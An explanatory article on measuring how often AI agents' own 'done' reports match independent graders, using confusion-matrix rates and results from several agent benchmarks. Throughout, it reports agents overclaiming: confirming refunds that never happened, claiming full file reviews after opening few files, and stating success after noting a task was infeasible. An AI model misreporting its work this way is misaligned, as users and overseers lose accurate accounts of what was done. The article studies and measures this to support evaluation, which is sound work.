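# Confusion-matrix metrics for AI agents' own reports of task completion

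## Treating an agent's "done" as a prediction about its own work

Confusion-matrix metrics for task completion are rates that compare an AI agent's own statement about a task with an independent check of the work. An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text) with access to tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a robot arm. A person gives it a task, and software then runs the model in a loop, where the model picks an action, the tool returns a result, and the model picks the next action. A coding agent can edit twenty files this way before anyone looks. By the time the loop stops, the agent has usually reported that the task is done, either in a closing message or through a dedicated function call.

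Agents sometimes report that a task is done when it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives the example of an airline agent that confirmed a changed reservation and a $686 refund when the database had no such record. People act on these reports. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, note that developers rarely follow each step of a long session, so the agent's report often becomes the main account of what happened. They annotated 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate collection of 339 claims that users had disputed and agents had then conceded were wrong, 69% overstated the task's success. Resolving a disputed report took an average of 4.3 more user turns and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

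Anyone who builds a system that treats an agent's completion signal as evidence of success should know how often that signal is wrong. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) argues this for agents that operate websites. Measuring the error rate requires a record of what the agent reported, a record of what it achieved, and a way to compare the two.

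### Runs, graders and final signals

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to termination. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial" and describes running several per task because a model's output varies between attempts. A grader is the independent check that decides whether the run succeeded, such as a suite of software tests, a database query, a reading of a simulator's internal state, or a human judge. Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent can end the transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

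At the end of a run, an agent makes a success claim if it explicitly states that the task is done, or a failure report if it explicitly states that it did not or could not do the task. Some runs end with neither, often because they hit a step or time limit. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents control robots by writing code, collects the claim in a fixed field next to the agent's written report. Other evaluations have to extract it from free text, and their extraction rules affect every count that follows.

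### The report as a test result

Medicine has a long-standing method for judging a signal that may be wrong. In the usual design, described in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023), researchers give patients the test under study, called the index test, and compare its results with a reference standard, the best available method for determining whether each patient has the condition. Engineers judge a spam filter in much the same way. They compare the filter's label for each email with the judgment of a person who has read it, and count how often the two agree.

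An agent's claim of success corresponds to a positive test result in medicine, and the grader's verdict corresponds to the reference standard. The condition being tested for is that the run passed. The arithmetic is the same, even though a positive result in medicine is usually bad news.

An agent's report counts as a prediction only if the agent makes it without seeing the verdict. *Fly-by-Code* (2026), a study of coding agents that control flying robots, hides task scores and success labels from the agent, so it has to judge completion from the evidence of its own actions. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also withholds confirmation that individual actions worked, because an agent could otherwise report correctly by echoing those confirmations. The word "prediction" describes this set-up and assumes nothing about what happens inside the model, so an agent that reports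 "success" out of habit has made a prediction, as has one that checked carefully first.

Unlike a blood test or a spam filter, an agent produces the work it reports on. The base rate, which is the share of runs that pass, therefore depends partly on the agent itself. Two models that attempt the same tasks face different prediction problems because they produce different mixtures of good and bad work.

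### Six cells

A confusion matrix is a table that counts the cases for each combination of prediction and true outcome. The version for agents has three rows for the agent's claims and two columns for the outcomes. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, with the following invented counts.

| | Grader: passed | Grader: failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success claim | a = 54 | b = 20 | 74 |
| Failure report | c = 2 | d = 12 | 14 |
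| No claim | e = 4 | f = 8 | 12 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Cells a and d hold the reports that match the grader. Cell b holds the overclaims, where the agent claims success on a run that the grader fails. Cell c holds the underclaims, where the agent reports failure on a run that the grader passes. This can happen when an agent misses the effect of its last action. In cells e and f the agent made no prediction, so there is nothing to mark right or wrong.

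The agent table has three rows and two columns, instead of the four cells of a textbook confusion matrix for a yes-or-no test, because dropping the bottom row or merging it with the failure reports can bias accuracy estimates. Medical tests have the same problem when scans are blurred or blood samples spoil. Stahlmann and colleagues found that most diagnostic studies leave out missing and inconclusive results or handle them with simple rules, and that this biases the accuracy estimates. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a three-by-two table with separate rows for positive, indeterminate and negative results.

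The table records only the agent's final verdict on the task in each run. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can describe unfinished work accurately and finished work inaccurately. A coding agent that repairs a bug but invents a test result still counts in cell a if the repair passes. The table also assumes the grader is right. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 once found a loophole in an airline's booking policy and failed the test as written, although its solution served the customer better than the expected one. If the agent had claimed success at the end of that run, the run would have counted in cell b.

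### The rates

Each rate is a count from the table divided by some group of runs, and the choice of group does most of the work.

| Rate | Definition | Cells | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of all runs that the grader passes | (a+c+e) / all runs | 60/100 = 60% |
| Overclaim rate | Share of failed runs that end in a success claim | b / (b+d+f) | 20/40 = 50% |
| Overclaims per run | Share of all runs that end in an overclaim | b / all runs | 20/100 = 20% |
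| Precision of claimed success | Share of success claims that the grader confirms | a / (a+b) | 54/74 = 73% |
| Underclaims per passed run | Share of passed runs that the agent reports as failures | c / (a+c+e) | 2/60 = 3.3% |
| Claim-conditioned accuracy | Share of explicit reports, of success or failure, that match the grader | (a+d) / (a+b+c+d) | 66/88 = 75% |

The false-give-up rate measures how often an agent wrongly reports failure or impossibility. One form is underclaims per passed run. The other counts feasible tasks that the agent declares impossible. This second form requires knowing whether the task had a solution, not just whether the run passed, because an agent can fail a feasible task and wrongly declare it impossible.

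The 20 overclaims in the example are half of the failed runs, a fifth of all runs and 27% of the success claims. Which figure is most useful depends on the reader's position. A customer who has just read "done" knows only that the agent claimed success, so the relevant metric is precision, which here means that roughly one such message in four is false. An engineer who wants to catch failures starts from the failed runs, half of which the agent reported as successes. A manager budgeting for repairs multiplies the number of tasks by 20%.

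In medical terms, precision is the positive predictive value and the overclaim rate is the false-positive rate. In a four-cell table, the overclaim rate would equal one minus the specificity, which is the probability of a negative result when the condition is absent. It doesn't here because some failed runs were silent. The example agent claimed success on 50% of its failed runs and reported failure on 30%, and the other 20% are the eight silent runs in cell f.

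Claim-conditioned accuracy ignores cells e and f, so the 75% in the example covers only the 88 runs with an explicit report. An agent could raise this figure without judging its work any better, by giving no report whenever a task became difficult. It is safer to print the accuracy next to the share of runs with an explicit report, here 88%.

### Equal success, different reports

Most published comparisons of agents rank them by success rate, which is the total of the table's left-hand column and ignores how the runs are split between rows. A second agent could also pass 60 of its 100 runs, but report failure on 38 of the 40 that fail and claim success on the other two. The two agents would tie on a leaderboard but differ greatly in practice. With the second agent, someone could retry or take over 38 failed tasks straight away, while the first leaves 20 failed tasks that look finished.

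Chen and colleagues found two real models that come close to this. Their benchmark, VIGIL, places a model in a simulated home, where it sees only a first-person camera view and must end each episode by reporting the state of the task. Out of 1,000 episodes, Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the required state in 404 and InternVL3.5-38B in 399. Doubao falsely reported success in 353 of its 596 failed episodes and InternVL in 49 of its 601, so their overclaim rates were about 59% and 8%.

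InternVL filed no report in 86% of its failed episodes, compared with 39% for Doubao. Its low overclaim rate comes mostly from these missing reports rather than from reports of failure. Only a table with a separate row for runs without a report shows this.

### A literal case: robots in a simulated household

In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) built a confusion matrix comparing agents' reported success with their actual success. Language models controlled a simulated robot, an arm on a wheeled base, in a home with a kitchen and a living room. The first task was to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard. The second, which began only after the first had succeeded, was to swap the mug and the cube. The robot could carry only one object at a time, so it had to find somewhere to set the first one down. To finish, the agent called a tool named End-Task and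 submitted a short account of its actions with a status of success or failure. The researchers call this status the agent's believed success. They determined actual success from the objects' positions in the simulator.

| Model | Cupboard task: runs | Passed | Swap task: runs | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 100% | 81 | 44.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18 | 100% | 16 | 100% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 400 | 80% | 320 | 66.2% |
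| DeepSeek V3.1 | 311 | 100% | 306 | 75.5% |

All three models that failed any runs claimed success on some of those failures. By the researchers' definition of belief, DeepSeek V3.1 believed it had succeeded in every trial. Its 306 swap runs work out to 231 passes and 75 failures, so all 75 failures belong in cell b and the overclaim rate is 100%. Its precision and claim-conditioned accuracy on the swap task are both 75.5%, the same as its success rate, because every run ended in a success claim. Both figures are slightly higher than the 73% and 75% of the invented agent above, even though that agent flagged some of its failures and DeepSeek's reports can't help anyone pick out the failed runs.

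Claude 4 Sonnet passed all 34 of its runs, so its overclaim rate is undefined (zero divided by zero). Those runs don't show how it would have reported a failure.

Shaji and colleagues also recorded a failure when an agent refused a task after ten repeated requests, so some failures in the study involved no work at all. They attribute these refusals to the model mistakenly concluding that it had already completed the job.

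These results come from 2025 models and provide little evidence about the agents of late 2026. The researchers ran DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines, compressed to 2 and 4 bits per parameter, and they warn that compression can degrade a model. Every trial started from the same layout, so the 306 swap runs are repeated attempts at one problem and may not represent household tasks in general.

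The study does show how a wrong status can affect later runs. The robot's software saved each End-Task report, with the status the agent had given it, to a memory that the agent could search in later runs. A failed swap labeled as a success thus became an example to follow. As memories accumulated, Qwen3 Coder got slightly worse at the swap task. The researchers suspect that the false labels were the cause, although they found the overall effect of memory on success inconclusive. They propose that a person or a separate model check the agent's verdict when the system stores it.

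## How claims and outcomes are recorded

Shaji and colleagues' robots ended each run by reporting one of two statuses, so sorting the runs into confusion-matrix cells took little judgment. In other evaluations, researchers have to choose which signal counts as the claim, how to treat a report such as "partly done", and what score counts as a pass. A single one of these choices can move an overclaim rate from 15% to 85%, yet papers often put them in an appendix.

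### Where the claim comes from

The claim field in *CodeActionBench* is a Boolean (a true-or-false value), so it needs no interpretation. The agent fills it in when it calls a function named "done" to end the attempt, which it is instructed to do when the task is complete or when it cannot proceed. Agents made this call 322 times in 675 attempts. In one of those calls, the agent left out the Boolean, and the researchers recorded that attempt as having no claim.

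Other interfaces let an agent stop but not say whether it succeeded. If the robots' interface had done the same, an evaluator might have read every "done" as a success claim. The published counts show how this would have affected three configurations. Each configuration pairs a model with a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop.

| Configuration (75 runs each) | Failed runs | Success claims | Failure reports | No claim | Overclaim rate from the Boolean | Overclaim rate if every "done" is a success claim |
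|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 20 | 3 | 14 | 3 | 15% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5, reference harness | 38 | 13 | 14 | 11 | 34% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 11 | 12 | 18 | 27% | 56% |

Of the three agents, Astra has the lowest overclaim rate with the Boolean and the highest without it. Astra reported failure on 14 of its 20 failed runs, and a stop action without the Boolean would not have recorded any of those 14 reports.

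A stop action is easier to interpret when the interface has a separate action for reporting failure, as in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran a three-stage agent on 361 OSWorld tasks. One stage checks whether the task is feasible, another writes a plan, and an executor operates the mouse and keyboard. The agent passed 290 tasks and failed 71. Of the failures, the agent claimed success in 64, ran out of steps in six, and was stopped by a content filter in one.

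The executor never used its failure exit in roughly 9,100 calls. Its prompt reserved that exit for unrecoverable errors and included an instruction not to second-guess the feasibility check. The check wrongly approved seven impossible tasks. In four of them, the executor wrote in its reasoning that the task was infeasible, then deferred to the check and claimed success. The missing failure reports are therefore partly due to the prompt, which is a good reason to publish the exact instructions on when to use each exit.

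A closing message can contain more than either of these, but it takes more interpretation. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch to the wrong repository and then reported "Done", which is a claim about the whole task. Another agent wrote that a function would filter out certain sessions before displaying results, but the code didn't always do so. That false detail doesn't show whether the agent considered the task finished.

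In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani used regular expressions (text-search patterns) to sort the closing messages from 1,730 failed runs of simulated customer service. One pattern matches completion language such as "successfully" or "all set", and the other matches language such as "I cannot" or "transferred to a human". A message that matches only the first counts as a success claim, and one that matches only the second counts as a failure report. The other 361 runs (20.9%) matched both or neither, and Advani labeled them ambiguous. In a 200-run sample that excluded the ambiguous runs, human labels agreed with the patterns 91.5% of the time. Counting every ambiguous run as a success claim would raise the overclaim rate from 36% to 56%. The patterns treat "shall I proceed" as a failure report. They also treat the bare words "has been" as completion language, so "your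 request has been declined" would match. Advani applied the patterns only to failed runs, so they supply cells b and d but not a and c.

### Signals that never vary

An agent's claim of success carries no information about the outcome if the agent makes it equally often on passed and failed runs. The agent that Kumar and colleagues studied claimed success at nearly the same rate on both, in 267 of its 290 passed runs (92%) and 64 of its 71 failed runs (90%). A claim of success therefore raised the probability that the run had passed only from 80.3% to 80.7%.

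The simplest case is a signal with only one value. In the AppWorld benchmark, coding agents do errands in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps, and finish by writing a status to a database. Advani collected 8,190 published AppWorld runs of four models and four agent designs.

| Agent design | Status "success" | Status "fail" | No status |
|---|---|---|---|
| react | 1,503 | 0 | 837 |
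| plan_exec | 1,099 | 0 | 1,241 |
| full_code_refl | 1,224 | 293 | 823 |
| ipfuncall | 790 | 161 | 219 |

The first two designs always write "success" when they finish, so every failed run that writes a status is an overclaim. The instructions may be the cause. *Toolcompass* (2026) prints a prompt that instructs a react-type AppWorld agent to call a completion function when the task is complete but does not request a status. An agent following that prompt has no obvious opportunity to report failure. Advani's runs come from older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and their prompts may have been worded differently.

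Advani excluded both designs and the 3,120 runs with no status, of which 2,078 came from those two designs and 1,042 from the two that remained. That left 1,879 runs, 1,425 with the status "success" and 454 with "fail". All 1,879 are failed runs in which the agent had a design that sometimes reports failure and got far enough to give a verdict, so they are not a sample of AppWorld runs in general.

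The status counts fill in more of the table for the two remaining designs. These designs reported "success" 2,014 times, and 589 of those claims were true (a = 589, b = 1,425). All 454 runs they reported as "fail" had failed, so there were no underclaims (c = 0, d = 454). Only the split of the 1,042 silent runs between e and f is missing.

Excluding a constant signal is reasonable when the interface gives the agent no real way to report failure. It's harder to defend when the agent has that option and never takes it, because the exclusion would remove the worst overclaimers. Advani's test excludes any design that never writes "fail". It would also exclude the agent of Kumar and colleagues, which had a failure exit and never used it. A better test is whether the instructions offered and explained a failure option. Even then, the reason for a claim can be unclear. In the simulated homes of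 Chen and colleagues, models often reported success after making no progress. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether a model had misjudged the state of the task or was using the report as its default way to exit.

### Reports with a third value

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to install the software behind a published research paper on an empty cloud machine. A hidden script then ran a short version of one of the paper's experiments. The prompt told agents to finish by writing a file with a setup status of SUCCESS, PARTIAL or FAILED, and to summarize the same information in a closing message. It designated the file as the official record, so the file takes precedence if the two disagree.

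Five models attempted 51 tasks each, and 181 of the 255 runs failed. In 102 of the failures the agent decided to stop, and the other 79 hit a time or step limit. Of the reports from the 102 runs that agents stopped, 60 gave the status SUCCESS, 32 gave PARTIAL, and 10 gave neither.

If the 79 cut-off runs are treated as having no claim, the overclaim rate is 60/181 (33%) when PARTIAL counts as a failure report and 92/181 (51%) when it counts as a success claim. Among the failures that agents ended themselves, the same change raises the rate from 59% to 90%. The size of the increase varies by model.

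| Model | Failed runs | SUCCESS | PARTIAL | Overclaim rate, PARTIAL as failure report | Overclaim rate, PARTIAL as success claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25 | 12 | 0 | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 37 | 15 | 0 | 41% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 47 | 17 | 20 | 36% | 79% |
| Grok-4.20 | 45 | 11 | 12 | 24% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27 | 5 | 0 | 19% | 19% |

GPT-5.3-Codex has the highest overclaim rate in one column and the third highest in the other, although its own runs are the same in both.

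Counting PARTIAL as a failure report fits the evidence better. Only one of the 33 self-stopped runs with that status passed, so a reader who took PARTIAL to mean failure would have been right 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues count the 32 failed PARTIAL runs as mismatches between report and result, yet they praise one of them as honest. In that run, GPT-5.4-Mini tried to build a storage system from 2011, could not replace an obsolete library interface, and stopped.

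An agent could report SUCCESS after only a limited check, because the prompt asked agents to confirm the setup with "a simple smoke test" and told them not to run the full experiments. GPT-5.3-Codex tested one installation on a toy model and wrote SUCCESS, but the hidden script then crashed because a library needed for the real experiment was missing. That run belongs in cell b because the setup did not work, but some of the 60 overclaims probably reflect the difference between the check the prompt requested and the one the script performed.

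Reports that omit a known gap raise a similar problem. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review every file in a collection and checked their tool calls to see which files they had opened. The recorded outcome is whether the agent opened every file, so an agent can pass with a poor review. A second model read the closing message and any saved report, and sorted the 774 incomplete reviews into 152 that admitted the gap, 213 that did not mention it, and 409 that explicitly claimed full coverage.

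Of the incomplete reviews, 53% contain an explicit claim of completion. Including those that do not mention their coverage raises the figure to 80%. For Grok-4.6 it rises from 10% to 76%, while for Claude Opus 5 it stays at 59% because all of its incomplete reviews mentioned their coverage. Strictly, a review that does not mention its coverage contains no claim and belongs in cell f. But a reader could easily mistake it for a finished review, so omissions should be counted separately.

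### Refusals, crashes and partial scores

Some benchmarks include impossible tasks to test whether the agent notices. *AnyAct* (2026) uses 198 OSWorld tasks, 21 of which are infeasible. An infeasible task scores one if the agent's final action is FAIL and zero otherwise. A correct refusal is therefore a failure report on a run that the grader passes, which meets the definition of an underclaim even though the agent made no mistake.

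Kumar and colleagues' agent correctly refused 20 of 27 infeasible tasks. If those refusals go in cell c, underclaims make up 6.9% of passed runs and claim-conditioned accuracy is 76%. If they count as runs with no claim, there are no underclaims and accuracy is 81%. Neither option describes what happened, so it is better to give infeasible tasks a separate table in which refusal is the correct report. That table has 20 correct refusals and seven overclaims. The table for the 334 feasible tasks has 267 true success claims, 57 overclaims and 10 runs with no claim, for an accuracy of 82%.

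A refusal should count only if it is explicit. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage done by agents, fails any run on a refusal task in which the agent neither refuses nor changes the system. Without that rule, an agent could pass by doing nothing.

Refusing a feasible task belongs in cell d, because the agent openly reports that it did not do the work. Smyth and colleagues left such refusals out. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined three of their five review tasks, which left 40 runs, and it hid or denied a gap in coverage in 34 of them (85%). If the 20 refusals on each declined task were counted as honest failure reports, the figure would be 34% (34 of all 100 runs). Because leaving out refusals limits the figure to tasks the agent accepted, a paper should say how many it left out.

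Crashes need different rules depending on what broke:

- If the test machine or network fails for reasons unrelated to the agent, the run should be repeated and the number of repeats published. *CodeActionBench* excludes documented infrastructure failures. Smyth and colleagues also reran eight runs that produced no review, which is more doubtful, since an agent can return nothing through its own fault.
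- If a provider's content filter stops the agent, the run should stay in the table as one with no claim. Users of the same system would meet the same filter.
- If the grader crashes, there is no verdict, and the run belongs in neither column until someone grades the saved result again. Kumar and colleagues counted one such run as a failure. With 71 failures, leaving it out would change the overclaim rate by little more than a percentage point.

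Evaluators also need to record why a run stopped separately from what the agent reported. Kumar and colleagues tested a small open model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on the same 361 tasks. It claimed success on 214 and reached the step limit on the other 147. They also report 142 self-declared failures, which must overlap with the runs that hit the limit. The model's claim-conditioned accuracy is about 62% to 63% if it reported those failures itself, but 45% if the label only marks runs that the limit ended.

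When a grader gives partial credit, a pass threshold turns the score into a verdict. Moving the threshold shifts runs between the table's columns without changing what the agent reported. Kumar and colleagues required a score of at least 0.99 to pass. Their main agent received partial credit on 13 tasks. If all 13 ended in success claims and the threshold were low enough to pass them, the agent's precision would rise from 81% to 85% and its overclaim rate would fall from 90% to 88%. For UI-TARS, lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised the number of passes from 113 to 115.

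An agent that reports a task as done is claiming to have done all of it, so a run should count as complete only if it earns full credit, with at most a small allowance for measurement error. The evaluator should set this threshold before looking at the claims. If many runs earn partial credit, reporting the confusion matrix at a second threshold shows readers how much the results depend on the choice.

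### The minimum to publish

Rates alone often leave part of the table unknown. *RUIBench* (2026), a study of interfaces for robot-controlling agents, reports three rates: the share of episodes with a completion claim, the share of those claims that are false, and the share of failed episodes that end in a claim. Together with the number of episodes, these give cells a and b and the totals for passed and failed runs, but they don't show how many of the episodes without a claim ended in a failure report and how many ended with no report.

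Published counts can also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues give the statuses of self-stopped runs that failed, but for the 59 that passed, they say only that one reported PARTIAL. Precision could be as high as 49% if the other 58 all reported SUCCESS, but the counts aren't detailed enough to calculate the actual figure.

*CodeActionBench* comes closest to full reporting. For GPT-6 Astra, it gives a = 54, b = 3, c = 1, d = 14, e = 0 and f = 3, which add up to the 75 runs. But its summary of all nine configurations combines correct success claims and correct failure reports in one column. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 15 runs and made 18 correct reports and 19 overclaims. These totals are consistent with a precision of 44% if 15 of the correct reports were success claims, or 21% if only five were.

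A paper should publish all six counts for each model and harness, the number of runs it excluded or repeated, and the rule for assigning runs to each cell.

| Count | Rule to state |
|---|---|
| a: success claim, passed | The signal that counts as a success claim, and the score that counts as a pass |
| b: success claim, failed | How ambiguous messages and partial reports were sorted |
| c: failure report, passed | Whether the count includes correct refusals of impossible tasks |
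| d: failure report, failed | The signal that counts as a failure report, and whether refusals of feasible tasks are included |
| e: no claim, passed | The time and step limits, and how a stop without a status was treated |
| f: no claim, failed | Which crashes, filter stops and silent omissions are included |

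## Overclaim rate and its two denominators

An evaluator who has all six counts can divide the overclaims in cell b by the total number of runs or by the number of failed runs. Published evaluations use both rates, and a model that looks better than another on one rate can look worse on the other.

### What each rate measures

Overclaims per run (b/n, where n is the total number of runs) measures how often a person who gives an agent a task receives a false claim of success. The overclaim rate, b/(b+d+f), measures how often the agent claims success when it has failed.

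The failure rate, which is the share of runs that the grader fails, links the two:

b/n = b/(b+d+f) × (b+d+f)/n

Overclaims per run therefore equals the overclaim rate times the failure rate. For the invented agent with 100 runs, 50% × 40% = 20%.

An agent that fails 2% of its runs can't overclaim on more than 2% of them, even if it reports every failure as a success. An agent that gets better at the tasks will overclaim on fewer runs, even if it still reports the same share of its failures as successes.

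The overclaim rate removes that effect, but it is computed from fewer runs, and a very good agent produces hardly any failures to examine. It also requires a verdict on every silent run, because the denominator includes the failed ones (cell f) but not the passed ones (cell e).

The two rates rank a pair of models differently when one model fails much more often and the other is somewhat more likely to overclaim after failing. If model B has the higher overclaim rate among failed runs, model A still overclaims on a larger share of all its runs when the ratio of A's failure rate to B's exceeds the ratio of B's overclaim rate to A's.

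A team can use overclaims per run to predict how many false reports it will receive only if the evaluator measures the figure on tasks like the team's own. The overclaim rate is better for comparing how two models report failure.

### File reviews in OverclaimBench

OverclaimBench is the name that Smyth and colleagues gave to their file-review test. It has five scenarios:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
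- a security review of cloud infrastructure settings (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- a check of a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a work plan for a software team, based on its list of pending tasks (519 files)

Each collection fits in the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model tested, so lack of space is an unlikely reason for those models to leave files unread. The prompts applied no pressure and asked the agent to state how it had scoped its review.

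A run passes if the agent's tools returned at least one distinctive line from every file. Even by this lenient standard, agents failed 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 17.8% of the runs that passed, the agent had read less than half of the lines.

Because the grader checks only which files the agent opened, an overclaim can come with a good review or a bad one. In one overclaim, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and reported reading all 240. In another, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 payments files and reported reading them all, but still found three of the four defects the researchers had planted there. GPT-5.6 Sol read only 57% of the lines in the proofs, but it read part of every file, so the grader did not count its claim to have read all 240 as an overclaim.

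Runs that left files unread missed more of the planted defects. The miss rate was 58% for runs that explicitly overclaimed and 77% for runs whose reports disclosed a gap, compared with 32% for runs that touched every file. Readers of the reports that disclosed a gap at least knew that the review was incomplete.

The table gives both rates for all 12 models. The last column also counts reviews that did not mention the gap, which Smyth and colleagues group with the explicit overclaims as "misleading".

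| Model | Runs | Incomplete | Overclaims | Overclaims per run | Overclaim rate | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 75 | 48 | 48% | 64.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 36 | 36% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 39 | 39% | 73.6% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 78 | 44 | 44% | 56.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100 | 82 | 28 | 28% | 34.1% | 90.2% |
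| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 59 | 34 | 34% | 57.6% | 94.9% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 82 | 8 | 8% | 9.8% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 40 | 22 | 55% | 55.0% | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 60 | 31 | 31% | 51.7% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 60 | 35 | 35% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 67 | 42 | 42% | 62.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 57 | 42 | 42% | 73.7% | 82.5% |
| All | 1,140 | 774 | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% | 80.4% |

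Sonnet 5 overclaims in 48% of all its runs and Fable 5 in 39%, so a user would see fewer false claims from Fable. Among incomplete runs the order reverses, with Sonnet overclaiming in 64.0% and Fable in 73.6%. Sonnet's rate over all runs is still higher because it left 1.42 times as many reviews incomplete, while Fable's rate among incomplete runs was only 1.15 times Sonnet's. Differences of nine or ten points can easily arise by chance with this many runs, and neither rate adjusts for the scenarios in which each model failed, which may have differed. But the same reversal also appeared in two further sets of 100 runs per model.

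GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's most economical model of the three, and Sol, its flagship, overclaim on nearly the same share of their incomplete runs, 56.4% and 57.6%. As a share of all runs, Luna overclaims on 44% and Sol on 34%, because Sol finished more of its reviews. Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on misleading reports among incomplete runs in either the Claude or the GPT family.

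Gemini 3.1 Pro's rank changes the most between the two metrics, from first in overclaims per run to ninth in overclaim rate. It completed none of its 40 reviews, so its failure rate is 100% and the two figures are equal. All 40 reviews come from the proof and planning scenarios, the only two it did not refuse.

The definition of a false report matters as much as the denominator. Counting omissions as false reports brings Grok-4.6, which has the lowest overclaim rate in the table, level with Fable 5, which has the second highest. The reversal between Sonnet and Fable also disappears, because Sonnet is then worse on both denominators.

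The sorting is also least certain at the boundary between a claim and an omission. Smyth and colleagues had the judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, sort each incomplete review eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them. Of the 69 reviews with mixed verdicts, 43 were split between explicit overclaim and omission.

The researchers designed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models. They chose large collections with related evidence spread over many files, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims. An easier set of reviews would have a lower failure rate and so fewer overclaims per run. The 35.9% in the bottom row is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often agents overclaim in ordinary work.

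### When the agent finishes more of the work

A second experiment in OverclaimBench lowered the failure rate on the same tasks. Six models did the five reviews under two instructions, with 100 runs per model under each. One instruction required the model to work alone, and the other required it to give substantial parts of the review to subagents, which are agents it starts and directs. Each cell below gives the result for working alone, then the result with subagents.

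| Model | Incomplete reviews | Overclaims per run | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 → 57 | 45% → 34% | 60.8% → 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 → 6 | 21% → 5% | 75.0% → 83.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 → 22 | 37% → 18% | 64.9% → 81.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61 → 22 | 44% → 14% | 72.1% → 63.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75 → 64 | 30% → 15% | 40.0% → 23.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 → 24 | 30% → 12% | 63.8% → 50.0% |
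| All | 342 → 195 | 34.5% → 16.3% | 60.5% → 50.3% |

Overclaims per run fell for every model, and by more than half overall. Most of that fall came from the models completing more reviews. If the overall overclaim rate had stayed at 60.5%, the lower failure rate alone would have reduced overclaims per run from 34.5% to 19.7%.

With subagents, Opus 5 and Fable 5 overclaimed on fewer runs overall but on a larger share of the runs they failed. The Opus share is based on only six incomplete reviews. Fable's increase, from 37 of 57 failed runs to 18 of 22, is based on somewhat more data.

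Fable's incomplete reviews also missed a smaller share of the files when it delegated, about 10% compared with about 28% when it worked alone, judging by the average share of files touched. In the main experiment, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, which suggests that small gaps may not be easier to overlook than large ones. Another possibility is that the main agent repeats its subagents' claims without checking them. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged this behavior in Opus 5.

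The GPT models' overclaim rates fell mainly because omissions replaced explicit claims. Across these three models, 94.5% of incomplete reviews were misleading without subagents and 98.2% with them. Overclaims per run fell in all six models, so users receive fewer false reports, but the reviews that stay incomplete are no easier to recognize.

### Customer service and personal apps

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the grader checks the result itself. A customer-service run fails if the final state of the database doesn't match what the task required. An overclaim is therefore a false statement about an outcome, such as saying that a refund was issued when it wasn't. So the rates aren't directly comparable with those from OverclaimBench.

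Eight models made 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. They failed 1,730 of the runs. Advani found overclaims in 616 of those failures, an overclaim rate of 35.6%. With all runs as the denominator, the figure is 6.2%.

| Domain | Runs | Failure rate | Overclaim rate | Overclaims per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
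| Airline and retail | 5,826 | 22.1% | 46.7% | 10.3% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 10.9% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 17.5% | 35.6% | 6.2% |

A telecom customer was about 28 times less likely to receive an overclaim than an airline or retail customer. The lower failure rate accounts for a factor of two and the lower overclaim rate for a factor of about 14. Advani's text patterns for finding claims left some closing messages unsorted, but this can't explain the difference. Even if all of them were success claims, the overclaim rate would still be about 21% in telecom, compared with 62% in airline and 71% in retail.

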